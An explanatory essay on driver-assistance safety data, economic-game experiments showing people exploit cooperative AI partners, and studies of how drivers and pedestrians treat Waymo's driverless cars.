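Annoyance is a likely reason drivers turn off lane departure warnings more often than front crash prevention. Lane departure warnings may sound whenever a driver crosses a line on purpose without signalling, while front crash prevention seldom intervenes. Parasuraman and Riley found that needless warnings are a common cause of disuse in other kinds of automation. The risk of needless warnings also limits how strictly carmakers can enforce attention. In the Tesla study, about half of the warnings went to people who already had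 a hand on the wheel, and stricter checks with the same sensor would have produced more of these needless warnings.

A driver who switches off lane centring because she finds it tiring to supervise gives up some comfort but may be no less safe. Switching off emergency braking is different, because that system acts only when she has failed to brake and otherwise leaves her to drive.

### Whether partial automation reduces crashes

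Researchers have not shown that partial automation reduces crashes. In 2024, IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported on Nissan and BMW cars with and without it. They found little evidence that it prevented crashes beyond what those cars' other safety features already did.

Tesla has said that Full Self-Driving is far safer than human driving. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation that found the analysis behind this claim weak and misleading. NHTSA had already identified a problem with Tesla's Autopilot crash data, since the company mostly learned of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

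Comparisons of crashes per mile can also mislead because people use automation on easier roads. Suppose cars crash twice per million miles in cities and once per million on highways, whether or not the automation is on. If people do half of their manual driving on highways but 90% of their automated driving there, the overall rate will be 1.5 crashes per million miles for manual driving and 1.1 for automated driving. Automation will appear to prevent 27% of crashes even though it has no effect.

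The same gaps in the data make it hard to show that partial automation increases crashes. NHTSA found a pattern of crashes that attentive drivers could have avoided, but it said the crash rate with Autopilot was uncertain. The safety records of driverless cars don't resolve this uncertainty either, because those cars don't depend on a driver to supervise them. A fair test would compare the same models with and without partial automation, on the same kinds of road and with similar drivers, and count every crash, including any just after the system switches off.

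## Why people who trust a machine may still not cooperate with it

When a machine works for someone else, people may judge it correctly and take advantage of it. For example, a driver who meets a driverless car on a narrow road may keep going because he trusts it to brake. Drivers who stop watching the road, by contrast, expect too much of a car that is working for them.

Researchers study such conflicts with economic games, in which the money each player earns depends on every player's choices. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) used five games to find out why people cooperate less with machines than with other people. People might expect machines to act selfishly. Or they might expect machines to cooperate, but be more willing to take advantage of a cooperative machine than of a cooperative person, a tendency called algorithm exploitation.

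### Two games and a narrowed road

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points. If she cooperates instead, the second player decides the outcome. He can cooperate too, so that both get 70, or take 100 for himself and leave her with nothing. Cooperating makes sense for her only if she trusts him, but he doesn't need to trust her because she has already moved when he chooses.

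In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 70 each | You get 0, the other gets 100 |
| You defect | You get 100, the other gets 0 | 30 each |

Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both defect than if both cooperate.

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, describe a cooperation problem on the road. A broken-down truck narrows the road, but two cars can pass each other if both slow down. If only one slows down, the other can push through and force it to brake. If neither slows down, both have to stop, and they take longer to get past than if both had slowed down.

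This fits the Prisoner's Dilemma as long as pushing on risks only a delay. If it risks a collision, the situation is closer to Chicken, another of the games, in which a player who gives way to someone pushing on gets 20 points and players who both push on get nothing. If the other player gives way with probability q, giving way earns 70q + 20(1 − q) points on average and pushing on earns 100q. A player who cares only about points should therefore give way if q is below 40% and push on if it is above. The more he trusts the other car to yield, the more he gains by pushing on.

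### Nine experiments in the United States

The 2021 experiments included 1,975 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each played one game once, for $0.50 plus a bonus of up to $2, and knew whether the partner was a person or an AI. In most of the experiments, the researchers described the AI as software being developed to be sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are. They programmed it to cooperate as often as people had in the same role.

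In the Trust game, with 403 participants, people who moved first cooperated about equally often with a person (74%) and an AI (78%). Those who moved second repaid a cooperative person 75% of the time but a cooperative AI 34% of the time, although they had expected cooperation about equally from both (79% and 83%).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 49% of people cooperated with a person and 36% with an AI. In Chicken, 69% cooperated with a person and 56% with an AI. People again had similar expectations of the two kinds of partner. The evidence from these two games is weaker because the researchers tested only for a fall in cooperation, and both results would have narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold if they had tested for a change in either direction.

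Another game, the Stag Hunt, tested whether people wanted to beat the machine even at their own expense. A player who defected against a cooperative partner finished ahead of the partner but earned 50 points instead of 100. The cooperation rate was 80% with an AI and 86% with a person, a difference that could be due to chance. People took advantage of the machine when they gained by it, but few gave up points just to beat it.

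First movers in the Trust game may cooperate only because they hope to earn 70 points instead of 30. The researchers therefore designed a game in which the partner, who had nothing extra to gain, took a risk for the participant. The participant could then split the winnings equally or take everything. Participants split the winnings with 43% of the people who had taken this risk for them, but with only 22% of the AI agents that had done so.

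### The comparison with Japan

In the summer of 2021, the researchers ran the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan, using a translation of the same instructions. They compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played these games in the earlier study, so only the Japanese data are new.

| Second movers in the Trust game | Expected the partner to cooperate | Repaid cooperation |
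|---|---|---|
| United States, human partner | 79% | 75% |
| United States, AI partner | 83% | 34% |
| Japan, human partner | 82% | 66% |
| Japan, AI partner | 70% | 56% |

Americans expected more cooperation from an AI than Japanese participants did, but repaid it less often. This is hard to explain if more trust in a machine leads to more cooperation with it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated with people 41% of the time and with AI agents 42% of the time.

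Karpus and colleagues describe algorithm exploitation as absent in Japan, but their results can't establish that. Although the gap between 66% and 56% could be due to chance, the study had only a 23% probability of detecting a real effect of that size. The results better support the conclusion that the gap between human and AI partners was smaller in Japan than in the United States, and even this was clear only in the Trust game.

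On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited an AI reported average guilt of 0.7, compared with 1.5 for those who had exploited a person. Japanese participants reported about the same guilt whether they had exploited an AI (2.5 on average) or a person.

These answers came only from people who had chosen to exploit their partner. If guilt holds people back, those who would have felt the most guilt are missing from the averages. The answers also came afterward, so they can't show that guilt, or its absence, caused the choice.

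### When cooperation pays for the machine

Suppose a machine moves first in the Trust game and its designers want it to earn as many points as possible. If people repay its cooperation at a rate r, cooperating earns 70r points on average, and ending the game earns a safe 30. Cooperation pays only if

70r > 30, or r > 3/7, which is about 43%

The machine would average 39 points by cooperating at the Japanese repayment rate of 56%, but only 24 at the American rate of 34%, where it would do better to end the game. The American rate is based on 77 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 45%, so it is probably, but not certainly, below the break-even point.

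If the machine stops cooperating, the people who exploited it lose as well. At the American rate, second movers average about 90 points against a cooperative AI, but they get 30 if it ends the game. Each person gains by exploiting the machine, but together they may lead its designers to make it less cooperative. Karpus raised this problem in *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), a press release from LMU Munich, which led the research. He asked whether a polite self-driving car should become more aggressive in order to be useful if drivers won't let it join from a side road.

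There may be another way. Let R be what the machine earns when people repay it, S what it earns when they exploit it, and P its safe payoff. It breaks even when

r = (P − S)/(R − S)

In the Trust game, S is zero. If it were 20 points, the break-even rate would fall from 43% to 20%, and cooperating would earn more points than not cooperating, even with the American participants. Designers may therefore be able to keep a machine cooperative by limiting what it loses when people exploit it, without changing how people behave. For example, a driverless car can reasonably give way more often if it loses three seconds each time someone cuts in than if it gets stuck at a junction for several minutes.

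### Why people treat machines differently

One explanation is that failing to cooperate with a machine doesn't seem to hurt anyone. Many people dislike leaving a partner with much less than themselves, but that concern may disappear if the partner has no use for money. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) describes a survey of 299 people in which average agreement that machines need or desire money was 26 out of 100, compared with 83 for humans.

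People also have less reason to feel guilty or fear disapproval when there is no victim. A driver who cuts in front of another person may get an angry look, which a driverless car can't give.

People may also withhold cooperation because they don't see a machine's cooperation as a compromise. When one driver slows down for another, she appears to give up something she wanted, and the other driver can return the favour by letting her through next time. He may feel that he owes nothing to a car that slows down because its makers programmed it to.

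The 2021 results count against two other explanations. Americans expected as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, whereas people who cooperate less with members of another group often do so because they expect less cooperation from them. The researchers also found no sign that people thought more deliberately about their choices when facing an AI.

Researchers have not settled why Japan differs. Japanese participants may be more likely to believe that robots have feelings, to worry about their own reputation, or to think of a person who benefits when the machine does well. Language and economic conditions also differ between the countries, so the result may not reflect a general Japanese attitude to machines.

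### Telling people who benefits

In the games played in Japan, nobody received the AI's points. A driverless car usually has a passenger, and it has an owner even when it is empty. The earlier study partly tested whether having a beneficiary matters by telling some Americans that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. They still exploited the AI in the Trust game, but an institution is a vaguer beneficiary than a person.

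Von Schenk and colleagues tested the question more directly. When they examined the instructions of 160 earlier experiments, they found that 132 had told people nothing about what happened to the machine's earnings. In their own experiment, 899 Americans made repeated choices between two ways of dividing money, one of which was better for themselves. The researchers varied what they told people about the partner:

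| Partner, and who received its earnings | How often people shared |
|---|---|
| A person, who kept them | 30% |
| A machine, earnings to another participant | 24% |
| A machine, earnings to its programmer | 24% |
| A machine, no information | 14% |
| A machine, which kept them | 13% |
| A machine, earnings to nobody | 9% |

Telling people that a human would benefit from the machine's earnings closed about 60% of the gap between machines and people, compared with telling them nothing. People who were told nothing behaved like those who knew that the machine kept the money. The researchers concluded that people tend to believe whatever suits their own interests about the machine's earnings. If so, the driver on the narrow road may assume that the driverless car is empty because it is convenient to think so.

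Having a machine as partner also had a fairly small effect in a study where a real person always stood to gain or lose. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games in which an early version of ChatGPT sometimes decided on another participant's behalf. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 49% cooperated when ChatGPT decided for the other participant and 56% when that participant decided in person. In a version of the Trust game, people returned 2.35 of a possible 6 units to someone ChatGPT had decided for and 2.55 to someone who had decided in person.

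Distrust also played a part here. Only 62% of participants trusted their partner with money when ChatGPT would decide whether to return any, compared with 74% when the partner would decide, and participants rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people. They were partly wrong, because ChatGPT always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although it often returned little in the Trust game. But distrust can't explain why participants returned less themselves, because they made that choice on the assumption that their partner had already trusted them.

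When participants didn't know whether they were dealing with ChatGPT or a person, they behaved as they did towards people. A company could therefore get more cooperation by hiding the fact that people are dealing with a machine. This would be deceptive, and it could backfire if people began to suspect that any stranger online was a machine and treated all strangers there worse.

### Conversation and repeated play

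In the Karpus experiments, people could not talk to the AI and would never meet it again. Language models let researchers test what happens when people can talk to the machine first. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, had 1,152 people play several rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round. Players exchanged messages before choosing whether to cooperate, and knew whether their partner was a person or a machine.

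The researchers gave each AI agent one of three characters. Selfish agents pursued only their own interest, cooperative agents tried to help the human player, and fair agents balanced their own interest against the common one. People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people, but significantly less with the cooperative agents, even though those agents kept every promise and people rated them as more trustworthy and likeable than human partners.

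Much as in the American Trust game, people exploited a partner they thought well of. The fair agents sometimes broke promises, which may have made people less sure that they could defect safely. But the agents also differed in what they wrote, so the experiment doesn't show that occasionally breaking promises makes people more cooperative.

Meeting the same partner again changes the incentives. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), students at two British universities played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Each player earned 30 points a round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. A player who defected while the other cooperated earned 37.

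Against a partner who never cooperates again after a defection, a player who defects gains 7 points once and then loses 13 in every later round. If the game has an 80% chance of continuing after each round, there will be four more rounds on average, so the expected loss is 52 points. A purely selfish player should therefore cooperate with such a partner, even without guilt.

Most participants played with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the researchers told them so. Without any conversation, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. Chatting once before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. Another group chatted with a human partner before every round and cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who played the AI, although the difference in the last three games alone could be due to chance.

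People also played differently against the AI. An estimated 40% of those who chatted with it every round always cooperated, compared with 15% of those with a human partner. The most common strategy with a human partner was to copy that partner's previous move. When cooperation with the AI broke down, the human almost always defected first.

These results show that people can cooperate well with a machine they know is a machine. It is unclear whether chatting removed a reluctance to cooperate with machines, because the experiment had no group in which two people played without chatting. GPT-5.2 nearly always began by cooperating, but it punished defection for longer than people did.

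Repeated interaction alone may not be enough to make people cooperate with machines. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), almost 2,000 people played a 20-round game in groups of four. In each round, players decided how much to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each token a player put in returned only 0.4 of a token to that player, so everyone had a reason to let the others contribute.

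All the players were human, but the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines, which removed any difference in how the partners actually behaved. People who thought they were playing with machines contributed less, and the gap remained when players could see each other's contributions, pay to reward one another, or pay to punish one another.

The gap disappeared only when players could both reward and punish. The researchers tentatively attribute this to how people reacted to rewards. With rewards alone, those who believed their partners were machines tended to contribute less after receiving two or three rewards, as if testing how little they could get away with. They stopped doing this when punishment was also possible. The gap may also have closed partly because the combination brought no improvement among people who thought their partners were human. The estimate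 is too imprecise to rule out a remaining gap of up to 2.3 tokens, which is about the smallest gap consistent with the results of the basic game.

### How far the American result reaches

The 34% repayment rate comes from a single choice by anonymous workers playing for at most $2. A driver makes similar choices every day, partly by habit, and a mistake can hurt someone. Participants also knew little about the AI beyond its description, since they saw it make only one choice. The American data date from 2020 or earlier, before most people had talked to a language model.

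Attitudes may have changed since then. Schneier, in *Human Trust of AI Agents*, cites a newer experiment in which people played a number-guessing game against other people and against language models. They chose lower numbers against the models, which is the better strategy against opponents who reason carefully. The researchers concluded that people expected the models to be both rational and cooperative. In a game like Chicken, expecting cooperation could make people less willing to yield.

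The experiments also measured trust as a prediction that the partner would cooperate. This is narrower than Lee and See's concept of trust, because an American second mover could correctly predict that the AI would cooperate without thinking it was on his side.

Together, the later experiments make it unlikely that people have a fixed tendency to exploit machines. Cooperation varied with the country, who benefited, whether people could talk to the machine, and whether defecting had consequences. The 43% rule remains useful because it can take any measured rate, but the American 34% is not a reliable input for a different machine and setting.

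### Robots that share a workplace

A robot that carries parts through a warehouse helps the person waiting for the parts, not the people in its path. For safety, it has to stop whenever someone steps in front of it, so a worker in a hurry can cut it off without losing any time herself, while the person waiting elsewhere is delayed. Training the worker to trust the robot's brakes would make cutting it off feel safer.

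The research on beneficiaries suggests telling her whom the robot is working for, for example with a screen showing which colleague is waiting for the delivery. The rostering system that asks a nurse to give up a free weekend could show which colleague will otherwise have to work it. The information has to be true, and staff should still be able to refuse. None of these experiments tested this approach at work, where people may have good reasons to put their own task first.

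Workers meet the same robots every day, which should encourage cooperation, but only if blocking a robot has later consequences. A robot can't retaliate as GPT-5.2 did, because it must always brake for people. The employer can respond instead, for instance by recording where robots lose time and giving them priority at marked crossings when nobody is in the way.

Robots can also affect how hard people work. In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo found that people who worked with robots performed worse than those who worked with other people, with the same financial incentives. The difference was largest under team pay. People didn't care about a robot's earnings as they would about a colleague's, and they felt no social pressure from a robot to keep up.

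Team pay depends heavily on such feelings. If four colleagues share a bonus equally, a worker whose extra effort adds $8 to it gets only $2. She may still think the effort worthwhile because her colleagues get the other $6, or because they would notice if she slacked off. If robots replace those three colleagues and the bonus formula stays the same, she loses both reasons. An employer who expects robots to save money should subtract this loss of effort from the expected savings, and may need to tie the remaining worker's pay more directly to her own output.

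Economists have run few such experiments with physical robots, so it is uncertain how much of this carries over from on-screen partners. The results also apply only where interests conflict. When a robot is bringing a worker her own tools, she gains by letting it through, and her main concern is again whether it works.

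## How other road users treat driverless cars

Recordings of real traffic suggest that drivers give driverless cars less room than they give other cars, even though most people tell pollsters that driverless cars make them uneasy.

### What people say

In November 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy. AutoSpies' *The Verdict Is In* (2026) reports that they were uncomfortable about the UK allowing such cars on its roads. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, and a partnership of Uber and Wayve had begun to appear in London a few months earlier. Unease was also widespread in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and the United States. Singapore was the exception, but only 43% there viewed the technology positively.

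Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a 2024 survey of 29 countries in which 57% of people were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Across the survey's questions on AI, country of residence accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in people's attitudes.

Most surveys ask about riding in a driverless car, which tells us little about how people feel when they meet one. An American poll, YouGov's *Driverless Cars*, asked about both:

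| "How safe or unsafe would you feel as…?" | Safe | Unsafe | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passenger in a driverless car | 25% | 64% | 10% |
| A driver in a city with driverless cars | 27% | 64% | 10% |
| A pedestrian in a city with driverless cars | 23% | 66% | 12% |

Most people answer these questions without having ridden in a driverless car. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 71% of whom said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one. Among the few who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of the rest. Riding may have reassured them, but people who were already comfortable were also more likely to try it. The same problem affects a survey described in Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, which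 found more acceptance in cities where Waymo operates.

American opinion of driverless cars seems to be moving in more than one direction. Broderick (2026) reported in October that people were becoming more open to them, in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. Gallup found that more Americans than in 2018 expect driverless cars to be common within five years, but that confidence in their safety has fallen. According to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*, Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026, but more of them considered using it.

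Los Angeles is one of Waymo's main markets, but *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 county residents had used a driverless taxi in the previous year. 9% considered such cars safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. The researchers at the University of Southern California could not tell whether people distrusted Waymo's technology or worried about how other drivers would react to it, as even someone who thinks the car drives well might.

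### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has published results for more than 270 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. Its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same five metropolitan areas, a reduction of 82%, from about 1,026 to about 185. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. These figures include crashes that other people caused.

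IIHS, an insurer-funded research body, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). It found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports that the researchers counted only Waymo collisions to which police would normally respond. This made the comparison fairer by excluding minor bumps of the kind human drivers never report.

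Waymo's figures have several limitations. The company compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, so the results don't show how the cars perform on motorways. Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (2026) reports that Waymo temporarily stopped driving on US motorways in November 2026 after a series of incidents. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Deaths are also too rare to compare reliably. At the overall US rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, about three people would die in 270 million miles of human driving.

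Jeffrey Tumlin, formerly San Francisco's transport director, has long questioned company reports that driverless fleets make streets safer. One of his reasons, according to Mass Transit, is that the cars add traffic by driving empty part of the time. If 40% of Waymo's miles were empty, an 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile would be a 70% reduction per mile with a passenger. The same article describes a recall of nearly 3,800 Waymo cars in spring 2026, after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and ended up in a creek.

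Despite these reservations, Waymo's cars probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets. The low rating in Los Angeles therefore looks like unwarranted distrust, at least if people were judging the technology. Other companies' cars may deserve less trust. In 2023, California suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

### Why a car that always yields invites others to go first

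In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball compares crossing a street in front of a car to the game of Chicken, since both sides would rather wait than collide. Pedestrians often wait even where they have priority, because the driver may be distracted or unwilling to stop. They would no longer have that reason to wait if they were certain that a driverless car would stop.

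Let b be what someone gains by going first, C the cost to them of a collision, and ε the chance that the car fails to stop. Going first is then better than waiting if

(1 − ε)b > εC, or ε < b/(b + C)

For someone who considers a collision 1,000 times as bad as a short wait, going first makes sense only if the chance of a collision is below about 1 in 1,000. If the car always stops, that chance is zero, so going first makes sense however little time it saves.

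Millard-Ball saw benefits in this as well as problems. Pedestrians would get around more easily, and planners could use the change to make neighbourhoods better for walking. But driverless cars would be slow in busy areas, which could put passengers off.

The argument depends on what people believe about the car. Two-thirds of Americans in the YouGov poll expected to feel unsafe near driverless cars, and a pedestrian who feels unsafe has no reason to step out in front of one. However, a car meets so many people in a day that a confident minority could still hold it up repeatedly. If it met 500 people who could go first and 2% of them did, it would have to give way ten times.

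### Cutting in front of Waymo cars

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, May 2026) tested whether drivers leave less room when they cut in front of a driverless car than in front of a human-driven one. It used a public dataset in which Waymo's cars had recorded their own movements and those of the traffic around them. In 25,906 scenes of about nine seconds each, drivers cut in front of the Waymo car 706 times and in front of another human-driven car 3,172 times. The study measured the gap from the rear bumper of the car cutting in to the front bumper of the car behind, at the moment the first car entered the lane.

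| Measure | In front of the Waymo car | In front of human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap at entry | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at matched speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gap of 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gap of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed difference | 6.90 km/h | 3.83 km/h |
| Median of the minimum distance | 12.10 m | 13.21 m |

The difference in median gaps is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two sets of gaps overlap a lot. If we picked one case at random from each group, the gap in front of the Waymo car would be smaller about 57% of the time.

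Drivers cut in front of the Waymo car at higher speeds, which might have explained the result. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, which left 291 Waymo cases and 1,007 others. The difference shrank only from 1.99 to 1.74 metres. Speeds could still have differed within that range, but speed probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

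The study treats gaps under 10 metres as risky, and these made up 68.0% of the Waymo cases and 51.8% of the human-driven cases. But the most dangerous gaps, under 5 metres, were rarer in front of the Waymo car. Drivers trying to exploit a car that always brakes would presumably produce more of these. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo car's reliable braking prevents these gaps, which is possible if it slows down before the other car has crossed the lane line. The human-driven cars may also have been in a wider mix of traffic, which would produce more very small and very large gaps.

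The study is inconsistent about which car was faster. It defines the speed difference as the speed of the car cutting in minus the speed of the car behind, and the median is positive, which means the car cutting in was usually faster. But it also states that the Waymo car, which was behind, was at least as fast in 91.4% of cases. The time-to-collision data fit the first statement. A time to collision exists only when the car behind is catching up, and the researchers could calculate one in only 61 of the 706 Waymo cases.

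In most cases, then, the car cutting in was pulling away, so the gap behind it was growing. At the median speeds, the gap in front of the Waymo car would have become as large as the gap in front of human-driven cars after about 2.3 seconds. The researchers nevertheless interpret the larger speed difference as evidence that drivers approached the Waymo car at a higher closing speed and expected it to make room. The example that the study replays in detail is one of the small minority of cases in which the Waymo car was catching up, at 3 metres per second.

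Measuring the gap in time instead of distance makes the result look stronger. The median speeds imply that the Waymo car was travelling at roughly 45 km/h and the human-driven cars at roughly 34 km/h. At those speeds, the Waymo car would have covered its gap in about 0.6 seconds and the human-driven cars theirs in about 1.0 seconds.

The study defines the minimum distance as the smallest distance between bumpers during the whole lane change. That includes the moment of entry, so the minimum distance cannot be larger than the gap at entry. Yet the median minimum distances, 12.10 and 13.21 metres, are larger than the gaps at entry. The researchers may have measured one of the two distances between the centres of the cars, which would add roughly a car's length. Until they explain the discrepancy, the exact size of the 2-metre difference is uncertain.

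The data also leave out the gaps that drivers turned down. Someone who cuts in with 8 metres to spare may have had no larger gap available. The study does not report how often drivers who could have cut in front of each car did so, which matters more for Millard-Ball's argument than how much room they left.

### Field experiments on following and merging

*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) summarises several experiments on real roads or test tracks. In one by Soni and colleagues, 18 drivers accepted smaller gaps when they interacted with an automated car. Soni and colleagues thought the drivers were exploiting the car's defensive driving.

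Zhao and colleagues had people follow an automated car and a human-driven one. People responded differently only when they could see that the car was automated, so the difference can't be explained by driving style alone, such as smoother braking.

Studies of how people drive behind automated cars have had mixed results. Rahmati and colleagues found that people followed an automated car more closely and varied their speed more. But Zhang and Talebpour analysed the same data and found that drivers' behaviour was less uncertain behind the automated car. In an experiment with nine drivers, Mahdinia and colleagues concluded that following an automated car could make traffic more stable and reduce the risk of crashes. Two studies of larger traffic datasets found that people left a shorter time gap behind an automated car, but one found these gaps less variable and the other found driving more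 volatile.

Following a car closely is also different from cutting in front of it. The driver behind doesn't take anything from the automated car, and if it brakes suddenly, he is the one who runs into it. He may follow closely simply because he expects it to drive smoothly.

Chung and colleagues examined 7,636 lane changes in the same Waymo dataset that Alhuraish and colleagues later used. They sorted each car's driving into a cooperative or a defective group, using features such as how long the lane change took and how sharply the car crossed the line. Waymo's cars fell into the cooperative group more often than human drivers, both when changing lanes and when another car moved in front of them.

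They then estimated what each side gained from each kind of driving. A social dilemma is a conflict between what is best for one driver and what is best for both. Only about 4% of lane changes presented one for the driver changing lanes, and about 11% did for the driver behind. Most of these dilemmas resembled the Stag Hunt or the Prisoner's Dilemma, and few resembled Chicken. In their simulations, repeated lane changes made drivers more cooperative over time, whatever the share of automated cars. Chung and colleagues present the work mainly as a demonstration of the method because the dataset contains inaccuracies. These inaccuracies are also a problem for the cut-in study.

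### Exploitation or a reasonable expectation

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller gaps. Drivers may deliberately take space they would not take from an attentive human, because they know the Waymo car will give way. Or they may sense that it brakes reliably and so consider a smaller gap safe. In the second case, their trust is well calibrated, and they would leave less room for any driver they judged equally dependable.

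American participants in economic games exploited AI partners that they expected to cooperate, so it is plausible that drivers deliberately exploit driverless cars. But a driver who cuts in with 7.58 metres to spare and pulls away barely delays a Waymo car. Waymo cars slowed by a median of 2.42 km/h in the two seconds after another car cut in, compared with 1.42 km/h for human-driven cars. If a Waymo car took five seconds to recover its speed, it would lose about a quarter of a second.

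The age of the data also makes it less likely that these drivers had learned to exploit driverless cars. Waymo released the dataset in 2021, when it offered driverless rides to the public only in the Phoenix area, and its test cars elsewhere usually had someone at the wheel. Most of the drivers in these recordings can't have had much practice with driverless cars. Drivers in San Francisco or Los Angeles today have had far more, and may behave differently.

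An experiment could separate the two explanations by using the same automated car with and without markings, and by varying whether drivers gain anything by cutting in. People who only trust the car's brakes should leave it less room when it is marked, whether or not they gain. People who exploit the car should cut in mainly when it gets them ahead, and should also go first when the marked car has priority.

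People who correctly expect a Waymo car to brake for them can still cause a crash, because a human driver following it may not brake in time. They may also expect the same of other cars with visible sensors, or of a partly automated car whose driver is looking at a phone.

### Obstruction and harassment

Some people have gone beyond cutting in and have obstructed or attacked driverless cars. In 2018, The New York Times reported that people in Chandler, Arizona, had thrown rocks at Waymo's vans and slashed their tyres. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. In 2024, two men in the same city stood in front of a Waymo taxi and asked the woman inside for her phone number while the car stayed still. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set several Waymo cars on fire.

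Setting a parked car on fire has little to do with whether it yields. The activists with cones were protesting against having the cars on their streets, so greater trust in the technology might not have changed their minds. But the two men relied on the car to stay put. A human taxi driver could have reversed, shouted at them or edged forward until they moved. These are individual reports, so we can't use them to estimate how often such incidents happen per mile or per trip.

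Passengers may still feel safer without a driver. In the Los Angeles survey, 21% of women considered driverless taxis safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for services with drivers, such as Uber and Lyft. A driver could harass a passenger, but could also get the passenger away from people outside the car.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo has responded partly by changing how its cars drive. In 2025, the company told The Wall Street Journal that it had been making them "confidently assertive". Its earlier cars were so passive that they sometimes held up traffic, and Waymo considered the change necessary to run a large service in a city as busy as San Francisco.

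Driving more assertively cannot remove the incentive that Millard-Ball described, because the car still has to brake whenever it would otherwise hit someone, but it can give people fewer opportunities to take advantage of that. A car that starts promptly at a four-way stop gives other drivers less time to go ahead of it, and one that stays closer to the car in front leaves less space to cut into. Where a road narrows to a single lane, a driverless car that had already entered the lane would leave the other driver little choice but to wait. But a driver who is sure that the car will brake can still refuse to wait.

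Alhuraish and colleagues recommend almost the opposite on highways, where they suggest that driverless cars leave at least 2 metres of extra space when another car might cut in. The extra space would give the driverless car more time to react, but it could also encourage more drivers to cut in.

People have complained that Waymo's cars now drive too much like impatient humans. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw one make an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because it had no driver. Federal regulators investigated Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses. Both problems could have come from software faults rather than from the effort to make the cars more assertive.

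Assertive driving also affects people who were not exploiting the car. A pedestrian with priority at a crossing may give it up when a car creeps forward, especially if she already feels unsafe near driverless cars. Waymo could avoid some of this by having its cars drive assertively only when they have priority over another vehicle, and wait for pedestrians as they did before.

Waymo's published figures show no sign of a large rise in serious crashes. Quartz reported that Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers over 220 million miles up to March 2026, and the figure three months later was 95%. But a running total is slow to reflect recent changes, and crash figures don't count pedestrians who gave way when they should have gone first.

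### Signals, unmarked cars and enforcement

Driverless cars could use lights or displays to show what they are about to do. A signal that the car is stopping helps a hesitant pedestrian to cross, but an impatient driver also learns from it that he can safely go first. A signal that the car is about to move off works only if the car usually does move off. If people learn that the car stops for anyone who ignores the signal, they will ignore the signal too.

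Companies could instead make driverless cars harder to recognise. In 2016, Volvo told The Observer that it would not mark the self-driving cars in a planned London trial, because other drivers might challenge them, for instance by braking hard in front of them. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this idea, since drivers changed their behaviour only when they could identify the automated car.

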